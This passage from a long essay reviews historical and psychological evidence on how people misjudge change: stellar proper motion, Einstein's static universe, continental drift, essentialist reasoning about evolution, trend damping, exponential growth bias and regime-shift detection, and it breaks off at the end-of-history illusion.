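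Early astronomers had little chance of detecting the motion of individual stars. Arcturus, one of the fastest of the bright stars, moves about 2.3 arcseconds a year. An arcminute is 1/60 of a degree, and an arcsecond is 1/60 of an arcminute. In an 80-year life, Arcturus moves about three arcminutes, or a tenth of the full Moon's width. The positions in Ptolemy's star catalogue are typically wrong by 23 arcminutes, and Arcturus takes about 600 years to move that far. Tycho Brahe's catalogue of 1601 cut the typical error to two arcminutes, which Arcturus covers in 53 years.

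In 1718 the English astronomer Edmond Halley compared the positions of four stars in his own day with those in the ancient catalogue, and announced that all four had moved. The standard account, as in *The History of Astrometry* (2012), treats this as the first convincing sign that stars move through space. Verbunt and van der Sluys checked his figures against positions calculated from modern satellite data. The shifts are in arcminutes, measured north or south of the Sun's yearly path, over about 1,800 years:

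| Star | Shift Halley reported | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| Aldebaran | 35 | 6 |
| Sirius | 42 | 39 |
| Arcturus | 33 | 69 |
| Betelgeuse | about 60 | 0.3 |

The shifts Halley found were mostly errors in Ptolemy's star catalogue. He was nearly right about Sirius because the catalogue happened to give its position accurately. It placed both Arcturus and Betelgeuse 41 arcminutes too far south. This error hid more than half of Arcturus's real movement and made Betelgeuse, which had hardly moved, seem to have moved the most.

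The French astronomer Jacques Cassini did better in 1738 by ignoring the ancient figures for Arcturus. He took Brahe's 1584 measurement, corrected it using better values for the tilt of the Earth's axis and the bending of light in the air, and found that Arcturus had shifted by five arcminutes. To check whether Brahe's instrument was at fault, Cassini repeated the calculation for Eta Boötis, another star Brahe had measured, and found a shift of only three arcseconds. Verbunt and van der Sluys regard Cassini's result as the first significant evidence that any star moves.

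Lack of data explains most of the delay in discovering that stars move. Theory may have contributed, since ancient astronomers believed that a rotating sphere carried the stars, but Hipparchus tested for movement anyway. Intuition explains very little. Brahe had warned that the ancient positions were unreliable, and someone who felt strongly that stars stay put would have blamed the old catalogue first. Halley instead believed in movements that had not happened. The Chinese astronomer I-Hsing made the same mistake in the eighth century, when he found shifts of four or five degrees, far too large to be real.

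### Einstein's static universe

In 1917 Albert Einstein applied his new general theory of relativity, in which matter curves space and time, to the universe as a whole. Most astronomers then thought the universe was hardly larger than the Milky Way. As O'Raifeartaigh, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2017) describe in *Einstein's 1917 Static Model of the Universe*, he started from the fact that stars move very slowly compared with light, and concluded that matter on the largest scale could be treated as permanently at rest. He also assumed that matter is spread evenly and that space closes on itself like the surface of a ball, with a finite volume and no edge.

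Einstein's equations had no solution for a static universe containing matter, because gravity would pull the matter together. So he added a constant, now written Λ, that acts as a repulsion. He wrote that the term was needed only to let matter stay nearly still, "as required by the fact of the small velocities of the stars".

Those velocities were weak evidence about the universe as a whole, because gravity holds the Milky Way together and its stars would move slowly even if the universe were expanding. Some historians think Einstein was wrong to generalise from nearby stars. O'Raifeartaigh and colleagues find his assumption reasonable, given that few people then believed there was much beyond them. The American astronomer V. M. Slipher had published evidence in 1915 and 1917 that many spiral nebulae were receding at 300 to 1,100 kilometres per second, but there is no sign that Einstein had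 heard of it. No one knew how far away the nebulae were until Edwin Hubble measured their distances in 1925.

In letters from early 1917, Einstein used an estimate of the density of stars to calculate that his universe had a radius of about ten million light years. Astronomers could see only about ten thousand light years. If the model was right, they had seen a tiny part of the universe and knew nothing about how the rest of it moved. Einstein apparently took the gap as a problem with the estimate, and left the calculation out of the paper.

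### Why it could not stay still

The paper has a flaw that Einstein could have found without a telescope. Let *a* be the size of the universe divided by its size when balanced, ρ the density of matter, *G* the constant of gravity and *c* the speed of light. If the matter has no pressure, general relativity gives the acceleration of the size, a″, as:

a″ ÷ a = (Λc² − 4πGρ) ÷ 3

Matter slows the expansion and Λ speeds it up. The universe can stand still only if the two cancel, at a density ρ₀ for which

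Λc² = 4πGρ₀

This is Einstein's own condition in modern symbols. Now suppose that the universe is larger than this by a small fraction *e*, so that a = 1 + e. The same matter fills a volume (1 + e)³ times as large, and the density falls to about ρ₀(1 − 3e). Putting this into the first equation, and ignoring terms as small as e², gives:

e″ = 4πGρ₀e

The acceleration therefore has the same sign as the displacement. A universe that is slightly too large expands faster and faster, because its gravity has weakened while Λ has stayed the same, and one that is slightly too small collapses.

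If a universe starts at rest, displaced from its equilibrium size by e₀, its displacement after a time t is e₀ cosh(t/T), where T = 1/√(4πGρ₀). Once t is well past T, the displacement is multiplied by about 2.7 in each further period of length T. In Einstein's model, T is also the time light takes to travel a distance equal to the radius, which is ten million years on his estimate. If his universe began one part in a million too large, it would be 1% too large after about 100 million years, which is less than a fortieth of the Earth's age.

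The theologian Richard Bentley had raised much the same problem with Isaac Newton more than two centuries earlier. Newton thought an infinite universe could escape collapse because the pull of the stars on every side would cancel out, and Bentley replied that such a balance would be unstable. Einstein did not ask whether his own balance was stable. This omission is some of the best evidence for static-world intuition in this history, because he could have checked without new data and would have had a reason to if he had doubted that the universe was static. But nobody else published the instability result until 1930, and Einstein mainly wanted to know whether relativity could describe the known universe without contradiction.

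### How Einstein changed his mind

In 1922 the Russian physicist Alexander Friedmann showed that Einstein's equations also allow a universe whose radius changes with time. Einstein replied in print that Friedmann had made a mistake, then found that the mistake was his own and withdrew the criticism. He wrote in a draft of the withdrawal that the solution could hardly have any physical significance, but deleted the remark before publication.

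The Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître reached similar equations independently in 1927 and connected them with observations. He argued that distant nebulae in an expanding universe should recede at speeds proportional to their distances, and the available measurements were compatible with this. He gave his paper to Einstein at a conference that autumn. Einstein made some favourable remarks about the mathematics but called the idea "abominable" from a physical point of view. Lemaître came away thinking that Einstein knew little about recent astronomy.

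Hubble published evidence in 1929 that galaxies' recession velocities are proportional to their distances, and in 1930 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington showed that Einstein's static universe was unstable. Einstein abandoned the static model in a paper of April 1931 and dropped the cosmological constant, Λ.

Popular accounts say that Hubble convinced Einstein that the universe is expanding when Einstein visited California in early 1931. Nussbaumer (2013), in *Einstein's conversion from his static to an expanding universe*, argues that the instability of Einstein's static model mattered more. Einstein's diary of the trip does not mention Hubble. In his paper that April, Einstein wrote that the instability was enough to make him abandon the model, even without Hubble's results. Nussbaumer thinks Einstein learned of the instability from Eddington, with whom he stayed in June 1930.

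This is a good argument against the popular story, but it may understate the importance of the observations. No record survives of what Einstein and Eddington discussed. If Eddington did explain the instability that June, Einstein still told an audience in California the following February that he didn't know the answer. At the same meeting he said that the redshift of the nebulae had smashed his old construction "like a hammer blow".

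Einstein also had a good reason to hesitate. Running the expansion backwards gave the universe an age of about ten billion years, but astronomers then believed that stars were more than a thousand billion years old. He could not have known that their estimate was too high.

Einstein's belief in a static universe is harder to excuse from 1922 to 1930 than in 1917. He disliked the empty universe that the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter proposed in 1917 because he wanted matter alone to determine the structure of space. But Friedmann's universe contained matter, and Einstein still thought it physically meaningless. Lemaître told him about the redshifts in person but did not persuade him. The simplest explanation is that a changing universe seemed wrong to him. Nussbaumer similarly supposes that an unchanging cosmos was common sense to Einstein in 1917. Even so, he held the belief less firmly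 than this suggests. In 1923 he wrote to the mathematician Hermann Weyl that if there was no nearly static world after all, the cosmological constant should go.

### Continental drift

Map-makers had noticed since the seventeenth century that the edges of the continents fit together. In the nineteenth century, geologists also found very similar fossils and rock formations on continents far apart, according to the historian of science Naomi Oreskes in *Continental Drift*. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. Most geologists accepted this only in the 1960s.

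Critics reasonably objected that nobody knew of a force strong enough to move a continent. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation or the tides might do it. Leading experts attacked his theory at a conference in New York in 1926, and Discover's *Continental Drift* judges that they were right about these forces. But the continents could still have moved even if Wegener was wrong about the cause. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the view that the papers from that conference justified rejecting every form of drift.

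Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, argues that geologists did not reject continental drift mainly because it lacked a mechanism. She argues that they had good reason to want a new theory. Many had thought that mountains formed like wrinkles as the Earth cooled and shrank, but the discovery that radioactive rocks produce heat had undermined this. Others explained matching fossils on different continents by proposing that animals had crossed the oceans on land bridges that later sank. That conflicted with evidence that the land floats on denser rock, which should stop it from sinking. The American geologist Chester Longwell admitted in 1926 that drift "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas".

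The opponents of continental drift accepted that the Earth changes. They believed that the planet was shrinking and that strips of land that had once spanned oceans had vanished. They rejected the sideways movement of the continents in particular, and some objected to how much they would have to unlearn. Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) reports that Rollin Chamberlin, a geologist at the University of Chicago, quoted a colleague as saying that to believe Wegener "we must forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years".

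The reaction to continental drift also differed between countries. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, describes American earth scientists as united against the theory and their European colleagues as more receptive. The ground feels equally solid in America and Europe, so a shared intuition that it doesn't move can't explain the difference, but different training and standards of evidence could. There were exceptions to this pattern, such as the British geologist Philip Lake, who accused Wegener of being blind to every fact against him.

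New data in the 1960s ended most of the dispute over continental drift. Researchers found stripes of alternately magnetised rock on the sea floor, in matching patterns on either side of underwater ridges. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and new rock records its direction as it cools, so the pattern made sense if rock formed at the ridges and then moved away on both sides. Nobody could have seen these stripes in 1926, and the continents move only a few centimetres a year, too slowly for the surveyors of the time to measure.

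A few geologists held out even then. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* mentions 1974 papers in which A. A. and H. A. Meyerhoff still criticised the theory. They cited the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who claimed that the way rock deforms was "fatal" to the idea of slow currents in the Earth's mantle, which were thought to drive the movement. They were still objecting to the mechanism after others had found good evidence that the sea floor moved.

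### Species and their essences

Biology offers the clearest link to ordinary people's psychology. Susan Gelman and other psychologists have studied how people apply essentialism, the belief in a shared hidden essence, to living things. *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution* (Shtulman, 2006) summarises research in which children as young as four believed that members of a species share traits nobody can see and are born with the potential to develop the same features. They expected, for example, that a calf raised among pigs would still grow up to moo. Researchers have found such beliefs in American, Maya and Brazilian children.

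Essentialism is useful for reasoning about calves, but it can obscure how natural selection works. If every tiger has the same essence, the differences between individual tigers seem unimportant, yet Charles Darwin's theory depends on them. Individuals vary by chance, and some leave more offspring than others, so the mix of traits in the population shifts. Many earlier theories of evolution instead had the whole species changing together, as if its essence were changing.

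Shtulman tested whether students today reason as those earlier biologists did. He gave 30 questions to 42 high school and college students at Harvard's summer school and to three people with doctorates in biology. He asked them to answer according to Darwin's theory, whether or not they believed it. Answers consistent with natural selection scored +1, answers in which the species changed as a whole scored −1, and ambiguous answers scored 0.

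In one task, people shaded five rows of five moths to show how a species might have darkened between 1800 and 1900. Someone who understands selection will draw a few dark moths at first and more in each later row. Someone who thinks the species changes as a whole will make every moth in a row slightly darker than those in the row before. The percentages below include the three biologists:

| Task | Fits natural selection | Species changes as a whole |
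|---|---|---|
| Shade moths over a century | 22 | 47 |
| Predict the beaks of woodpeckers whose food lies deep in the bark | 42 | 36 |
| Choose the best analogy for adaptation | 49 | 51 |
| Arrange fossil bacteria in a family tree | 20 | 40 |

In the woodpecker task, the second group expected chicks to have longer beaks than their parents because they needed longer beaks. For the analogies, people had to explain why a youth basketball team won more games than the year before. The option that corresponds to selection was that more players tried out for the same number of places. The other options were that the existing players grew taller or practised harder.

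The biologists scored between 28 and 30. The students' scores ranged from −22 up to the biologists' level, and the average for everyone was −0.5. A statistical grouping of the answers put only eight students with the biologists. Another 19 reasoned fairly consistently as if the whole species changed, and the remaining 15 mixed the two ways of thinking.

People who did badly on one topic tended to do badly on the rest, and a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in scores across the six topics. Shtulman takes this consistency as a sign that many students hold an unspoken theory. General knowledge of biology could explain some of the consistency, since a student who had understood a good course would do well on every topic, but it explains less well why the wrong answers so often took the same form. The sample was also small, and summer students at Harvard are not typical.

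Ninety-five per cent of the students agreed that species have changed over time, so the study does not show that people think species are fixed. Essentialism affected only how they explained the change. The result closest to a static-world intuition came from a task in which participants had to place fossils in a family tree with one living species. Forty per cent never drew a branch that had died out, apparently because they assumed that a species that needs to adapt will do so and survive to the present.

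Children can learn the basic idea of natural selection early. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist Deborah Kelemen and colleagues read children aged five to eight a picture book about invented animals called pilosas. Some pilosas had thin trunks and others had wide ones. When the insects they ate moved into narrow underground tunnels, the pilosas with thin trunks got more food and had more young. The children came to understand this, applied the same reasoning to other invented animals, and still remembered it three months later. Essentialism evidently doesn't prevent children from grasping the idea, at least in a simple case.

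Poor or missing teaching may therefore explain much of what older students get wrong. Shtulman (2016) cites a survey in which 60% of American biology teachers avoided evolution as much as they could and another 12% openly promoted creationism. However, ten of the 19 students who reasoned as if whole species changed did not deny that a class or book had adequately explained natural selection to them. A single lesson may not be enough to overcome a habit of thought that began at age four.

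### Cases chosen for their endings

Historians remember these episodes because something thought to be fixed turned out to change, so the episodes can't show how often such assumptions fail. To measure that, someone would have to list everything that scientists in, say, 1700 took to be constant, including the strength of gravity and the melting point of gold, and check how much of it turned out to change. They would also have to list mistaken beliefs in change, such as the idea that the Earth was shrinking and Halley's claim that Betelgeuse had moved.

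The cases are better evidence about causes. Improved measurements were decisive for the stars and the sea floor, but they should have made little difference if intuition were the main reason for static beliefs. The strongest signs of intuition are Einstein's failure to check the balance in his static model of the universe and his dismissal of Friedmann and Lemaître, and both concern one man. Cassini's results also show how reasonable a static belief can be. He examined more than a dozen stars and could firmly establish movement in only one. The others were moving too, but so slowly that he was right to report no clear change.

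## How people extend a trend into the future

Halley and Cassini had to decide whether the stars were moving at all. Someone who already knows that a thing is changing has to judge how far the change will go. For example, a shopkeeper whose sales have climbed for four years must decide how much stock to order for next Christmas. Psychologists study such judgements by showing people a series of past values and asking them to continue it.

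### Flattening the line

People usually expect a trend to continue in the same direction but less steeply than in the data, a tendency called *trend damping*. Michael Lawrence and Spyros Makridakis reported in 1989 that people's forecasts fell below the trend line when a series was rising and above it when a series was falling. Ian Eggleton found in 1982 that people damped a trend more when the points scattered widely around it.

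The usual explanation for trend damping was that people start from the last value and adjust it for the trend, but adjust too little. If sales stand at 500 and have been rising by 10 a month, the trend would take them to 580 in eight months. Someone who makes only 60% of the adjustment will forecast 548. On this account, trend damping is a milder version of the no-change forecast, in which people make no adjustment and predict 500.

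Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested this explanation against two others. One is that people might pull each forecast towards the average of the trends they have seen during the experiment. The other is that they might have learned from everyday life that growth tends to slow down, and expect the same of the series on the screen.

In Harvey and Reimers's first experiment, 793 people online acted as advisers to a company. Each person saw 20 graphs of sales over 50 periods, forecast the next eight periods by clicking on the graph, and then saw how close they had come. Some curves grew steeper, some were straight and some levelled off. In the 662 sets of answers that Harvey and Reimers analysed, people damped most of the steeper curves. But when a curve was levelling off, they forecast more growth than it implied, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. Adjusting too little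 can't explain anti-damping, because it would make the forecasts too low.

In the second experiment, people forecast straight-line trends and were paid for accuracy. Some saw a set of shallow lines and others a set of steep ones, with two lines common to both sets. People who saw the shared lines among steep ones forecast a faster rise for them than people who saw them among shallow ones. The steep group even exaggerated the slope of one shared line when its points were scattered, whereas people in the shallow group who saw a less scattered version of it underestimated its slope.

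That result suggests that people were averaging the graphs, so earlier researchers may have created trend damping by mixing rising and falling series in one session. Harvey and Reimers therefore ran a third experiment, in which 1,265 people each saw a single graph and had nothing to average it with. Damping still appeared, as did anti-damping to a lesser degree. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people already have an idea of how steeply things usually change and adjust their forecasts towards it.

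Someone whose forecasts lean towards a familiar rate of change will underestimate change in a series that is changing fast and overestimate it in one that has nearly stopped. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that people simply expect the world to stay as it is.

### Whether damping is a mistake

In the experiments it was a mistake, because the computer continued every series along the same curve. Real series often bend. A population of rabbits runs short of food, and a company selling a new kind of telephone runs out of people who don't have one. The standard equation for growth of this sort is the logistic one:

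growth per period = r × N × (1 − N ÷ K)

Here N is the present size, r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the largest size the surroundings can support. If K is 1,000 rabbits, a colony of 10 grows at 99% of r, a colony of 500 at 50%, and a colony of 900 at 10%. Over time, the colony's size follows an S-shaped curve. The early part looks like growth by a constant percentage, so someone who sees only that part can't tell what K is.

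Harvey and Reimers list many things that researchers have found to grow roughly this way, including tumours, donations after disasters and the spread of technologies. They also cite tests on thousands of real series in which weakening the trend improved statistical forecasts, at least at longer range. Lawrence and Makridakis thought such damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense", which seems right for an ordinary series.

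The evidence that people damp trends because of the trends they have experienced is weaker. Harvey and Reimers inferred this by ruling out other explanations, and they did not measure which trends their participants had experienced. A more direct test would compare people with different experiences. If the explanation is right, shopkeepers in a city that has doubled in size within ten years should damp a rising series less than shopkeepers in a town that has hardly grown.

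People also damp falling series more than rising ones. This may be because they have seen more things rise than fall, because they are optimistic, or because they expect a company with falling profits to do something about it. Expecting the company to respond is a reasonable use of knowledge that isn't in the graph, so it is hard to call a damped forecast wrong before the outcome is known.

Even when damping helps on average, a person can damp a particular trend far too much. The risk is greatest when a series is growing by a constant percentage and is still far from its limit.

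### Growth that compounds

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975. They showed people a pollution index for 1970 to 1974, which ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, and asked them to estimate its value in 1979. The index grew about 2.7-fold each year, and at that rate it would reach roughly 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants estimated less than half of that.

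But 22,000 is the right answer only if pollution keeps multiplying for another five years, to about 150 times its 1974 level. A person who has learned that growth slows down might sensibly give a lower figure. Questions about savings are a cleaner test because they fix the growth rate, so people only have to do the arithmetic.

Psychologists also disagreed about how people arrive at such low figures. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* sets out Wagenaar and Sagaria's view that people see that the series multiplies but use too small a multiplier. In their model, people typically took account of less than a fifth of the exponent. Someone who took account of exactly a fifth would multiply by about 1.2 a year instead of 2.7, and would forecast about 400 for 1979. Showing people more of the series did not help. Jones argued for a polynomial model, in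 which people continue the series as a different and slower kind of curve. Keren (1984) agreed in a reply to Jones, *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, that the underestimation was well documented and that the mental process behind it was less clear.

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made considerably smaller errors when the series they were extending was decreasing, whether they saw numbers or graphs. About a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the statistically correct continuation. One reason may be that a shrinking number can only fall towards zero, which limits the possible error.

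### A formula for the bias

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe the bias with one number, *a*, for how accurately a person perceives compounding. In their model, the person thinks that a dollar will grow to the product of (1 + *a* × *i*) over all the periods, plus the sum of (1 − *a*) × *i* over the same periods, where *i* is the interest rate. If the rate stays the same for *n* periods, this becomes:

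perceived value = (1 + a × i)ⁿ + n × (1 − a) × i

It is as if the saver left part of the interest in the bank, where it earned more interest, and put the rest under the mattress. With *a* = 1 all the interest compounds, which is correct. With *a* = 0 none of it does, and the savings grow in a straight line. For one dollar at 10% a year over 40 years, the formula gives:

| Accuracy (*a*) | Compounding part | Part under the mattress | Perceived value |
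|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45.3 | $0 | $45.3 |
| 0.5 | $7.0 | $2.0 | $9.0 |
| 0 | $1.0 | $4.0 | $5.0 |

A person with an accuracy of a half therefore gives an answer much closer to the completely biased one than to the right one. The midpoint between those two is about $25. The estimate is so low because halving the compound interest rate, from 10% to 5%, shrinks the result from $45 to $7.

Levy and Tasoff measured *a* in a sample of 569 people chosen to represent the American population. Participants answered questions such as what $100 becomes after 20 periods at 10%. The answer is $673, but without compounding it would be $300. They worked at home, could take up to a week and use any tools they liked, and earned up to 80 cents per question for accuracy. The median *a* was 0.53. A third of participants had an *a* of zero, meaning they ignored compounding completely, and 4% were fully accurate.

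Most participants knew what interest was, since 74% correctly calculated it over a single period, where nothing compounds. Accuracy was unrelated to education or age. Levy and Tasoff then showed some participants a graph of how $100 would grow at the relevant rate, but the graph made no difference to their answers.

Levy and Tasoff found that people who estimated compound interest with full accuracy had accumulated 55% to 90% more in assets than people with no accuracy, after allowing for income, age and education. This is consistent with people saving less because they underestimate how much their savings will grow. The causation could also run the other way, because people with savings have a reason to learn how interest works.

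The size of the error depends on how fast something grows and for how long. At 5% growth per period for 20 periods, someone who ignores compounding will underestimate the result by 25%, which may be no worse than the other errors in a household's plans. At the 4% a year that De Long gives for recent world growth, the same person would forecast a threefold rise over 50 years instead of a sevenfold one. The bias should therefore matter little in forecasts of next year but a good deal in forecasts several decades ahead.

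Neglecting compounding can also make people expect too much change, because this mistake in arithmetic understates growth but overstates decline. A car that loses 10% of its value each year keeps 35% of it after ten years. Someone who subtracts 10% of the original price every year will think the car worthless by then. Levy and Tasoff's model predicts this error for shrinking quantities, and they found it in their data.

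People also seem unaware of how much they lose by misjudging exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic, and found that the amount people would pay was barely related to how much the help would benefit them.

### Judging an epidemic

In March 2020 the new coronavirus was spreading exponentially, and people were following the numbers closely. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies conducted with Americans in the second half of that month.

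In the first, people guessed the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7% on average, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. They could not have been allowing for a future slowdown, because those days had already passed. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They misremembered, or never knew, how low the early counts had been, and a baseline that is too high makes growth look slow.

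In the second study, half the participants read a short warning that American cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget the virus spreads faster each day. Their estimates curved upwards more than those of the other participants, though still not enough, and they supported social distancing more.

In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Some had to write down a figure for every third day, so that each step called for one doubling. This group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of people who estimated only the final number, and the group was also more in favour of distancing and a lockdown. Lammers and colleagues used a statistical analysis to argue that the higher estimates produced the extra support. That is plausible, but the evidence for an effect on opinion (p =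 0.024) is much weaker than the evidence for an effect on the estimates (p < 0.0001).

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, studied the wording of such questions more closely. They asked 459 students in Switzerland, none of them in science or engineering, about an imaginary country with 974 infections. Some read that infections grew by 26% a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same thing. Thirty days contain ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024, so the country would reach about a million infections. The students were not supposed to use calculators. These were their answers:

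| Question and wording | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days, growth of 26% a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Infections after 30 days, doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| Days until 1 million infections, growth of 26% a day | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Days until 1 million infections, doubling every 3 days | 30 | 30 | 21% |

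Adding 26% of the original 974 every day would give about 8,600 infections after a month, so the median student who saw a growth rate had hardly allowed for compounding. Doubling times helped considerably, but they could also lead to overestimates. When the disease spread more slowly and the right answer was 13,000, the median student with a growth rate said 5,000 and the median student with a doubling time said 15,000.

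Asking about time instead of infections also removed the median student's error when Schonger and Sele asked what protective measures would achieve. Measures that slowed the growth in infections from 26% to 9% a day would prevent about 985,000 infections in the first month, but the median student who was given growth rates answered 8,600. When students were given doubling times and asked how much time the measures would gain before the country reached a million infections, the median answer was 50 days, which was correct.

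Part of this improvement comes from the units. A student who miscounts by one doubling is wrong by three days in one version of the question and by half a million infections in the other. But the share of students who underestimated growth, which doesn't depend on the units, also fell by about half or more. The choice of graph can also reduce underestimation. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people underestimated an epidemic most when they saw an advanced stage of it on an ordinary scale, and did better with a logarithmic scale.

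All these experiments treat the exponential curve as the right answer, but it would have been a bad forecast of the actual epidemic. The United States had about 200,000 known cases at the end of March 2020. Doubling every three days would have produced 6.4 million by the middle of April, when the actual count was about 640,000. Distancing was one reason for the difference, so the lower count doesn't show that its supporters were wrong. But a participant who underestimated the growth because they didn't understand compounding could easily have come closer to the outcome than one who calculated it correctly. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, accept that most processes of this kind have a ceiling and that logistic models may be better for the long run.

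A low forecast for a growing quantity has at least two possible causes, bad arithmetic and an expectation that growth will slow. Working through the calculation step by step corrects only the arithmetic. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher has to set a fixed growth rate, as Levy and Tasoff did, or ask people what rate they expect in later years.

### Solar power and the experts

Professional forecasters have computers that calculate compound growth correctly, but some have still expected far too little growth. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes yearly scenarios for the world's energy supply. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, and the agency's main scenario showed this rising to roughly 240 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The scenario implied growth of about 12% a year, but the actual rate up to 2016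 was over 40%.

Later editions started from the new, higher level and often repeated the mistake. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted their projections on one chart, where the actual number of panels installed each year climbs steeply while the projections in edition after edition level off immediately. If the world installs the same number of panels every year, total capacity grows in a straight line. Levy and Tasoff's formula also gives a straight line for a person who ignores compounding.

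The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario shows what would follow from policies that governments have already adopted or, in later editions, announced. Governments went on to adopt more. The US Energy Information Administration has defended its low figures similarly. Its reference case assumes current law, under which tax credits for solar power expire on a set date, but Congress has repeatedly extended them.

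This is a fair account of what the scenarios claim, and it rules out a simple diagnosis of exponential growth bias, but it doesn't fully explain why they missed in the same direction for so many years. Felix Creutzig and colleagues concluded in 2017 that energy models in general had underestimated solar power because of fast technological learning and policy support. These reinforce each other, because panels get cheaper as the industry makes more of them. A model that starts with too little construction will therefore keep the price too high, and then predict less construction because of the price.

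A scenario that holds policies fixed also assumes that governments will not change them. Modellers may do this only to keep their assumptions clear, but a minister who reads the result as a prediction accepts the assumption without noticing. Experts seem more likely to go wrong this way than by miscalculating.

Energy experts have famously underestimated the growth of solar power, but they have also overestimated the growth of nuclear power. In the early 1970s, official forecasts of how much nuclear power the world would have in 2000 were several times too high.

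### Noticing that a trend has broken

A forecaster also has to decide whether a surprising figure is a fluke or the start of something new. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give two examples from business. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn thought the mountain bike was a fad, and it lost its dominance of the American market. In the late 1980s Xerox moved resources to an X-ray method of making computer chips because it wrongly thought the whole industry was about to switch to it.

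Probability theory gives an exact answer in simple cases. Suppose a player draws balls from a bag in which 70% are red and 30% blue, and puts each one back. Before every draw there is a 5% chance that somebody swaps the bag, for good, for one with 30% red and 70% blue. The first ball is blue. A swapped bag yields blue 70% of the time and the original bag 30% of the time, so by Bayes' rule:

chance of a swap = (0.05 × 0.7) ÷ (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.11

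If the bag is still the original, somebody may swap it before the second draw. This adds 5% of the remaining 0.89 and raises the chance that the bag has been swapped to 0.15. If the second ball is also blue, the same calculation with 0.15 in place of 0.05 gives 0.30. A third blue ball brings it to 0.54. So the player should still bet on the original bag after two blue balls, but after three the odds narrowly favor betting on the new one.

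With other bags, the same three balls mean something quite different:

| Blue balls in a row | 60% and 40% red, 2% chance of a swap | 70% and 30% red, 5% chance | 90% and 10% red, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 11% | 69% |
| 2 | 7% | 30% | 96% |
| 3 | 13% | 54% | over 99% |

A player who answered 11%, 30% and 54% whatever the bags were like would overreact when the bags were similar and swaps rare, and underreact when the bags were very different and swaps common. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, meaning that people react to the latest signals but give too little weight to how noisy they are and how often the system changes.

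Massey and Wu tested it with 40 people at the University of Chicago, who had taken a median of three courses in mathematics or statistics. Each person went through 18 rounds of ten draws and said after each draw how likely a swap was. The mix of balls and the chance of a swap varied between rounds, and both stayed on the screen. Participants were paid according to their accuracy.

Massey and Wu fitted a model to the median answers and found that people paid little attention to the information on the screen. The true chance of a swap ranged from 2% to 20%, but people answered as though it ranged from about 3% to 10%. They treated a blue ball as about twice as likely to come from the mostly blue bag when it was actually 1.5 times as likely, and as between five and six times as likely when it was actually nine times as likely. Practice reduced this neglect during the first few rounds but did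 not remove it.

People reacted too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of bags and swap rates, a less symmetrical result than the theory might suggest. With clear signals and frequent swaps, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 percentage points, but it raised it by 12. With noisy signals and rare swaps, it should have raised the estimate by 6 points, but it raised it by 2. The shortfall in percentage points was larger in the changeable setting, as Massey and Wu predicted, but the shortfall as a share of the correct revision was larger in the stable one. The fitted model is therefore better evidence for system neglect than the raw gaps are, and the experiment on its own gives little support to the idea that people overreact to weak signs of change.

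*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* later repeated this kind of task while scanning participants' brains, and again told them the probabilities outright. Participants overestimated the chance of a change when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. They also treated weak evidence as stronger than it was and strong evidence as weaker. The economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found that people in laboratory tasks infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, and they report the same pattern in the prices of sports bets and financial options.

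System neglect may explain why the same habit of mind could suit one period of history and not another. The farmer on the Nile lived where lasting change was rare and the yearly signals were noisy, so he risked mistaking two bad floods for a new climate. Someone with the same habits who lives where lasting change is common and good statistics reveal it early will be too slow to believe it. That would look like static-world intuition, though the person has no special attachment to the present.

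The idea is harder to apply to a real economy or technology, because nobody tells people the chance of a swap. They have to estimate it from a reference class, and they can choose different ones. Two forecasters who reason perfectly from the same three surprising years will reach different conclusions if one thinks such breaks come once a decade and the other once a century.

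## How much change people expect in themselves and in society

The people in the trend experiments knew nothing about the company whose sales they were forecasting. People know much more about themselves, and most have opinions about how their country is changing. Research on these more familiar subjects seems to conflict. Some studies suggest that people underestimate how much their own character will change, while others find that they overestimate how much society has changed or believe in changes that never happened.

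### The next ten years of oneself

The *end-of-history illusion* is the finding that people report having changed more in the past than they expect to change over an equally long period in the future. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson named it in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), which reported surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They recruited nearly all the participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% were women.

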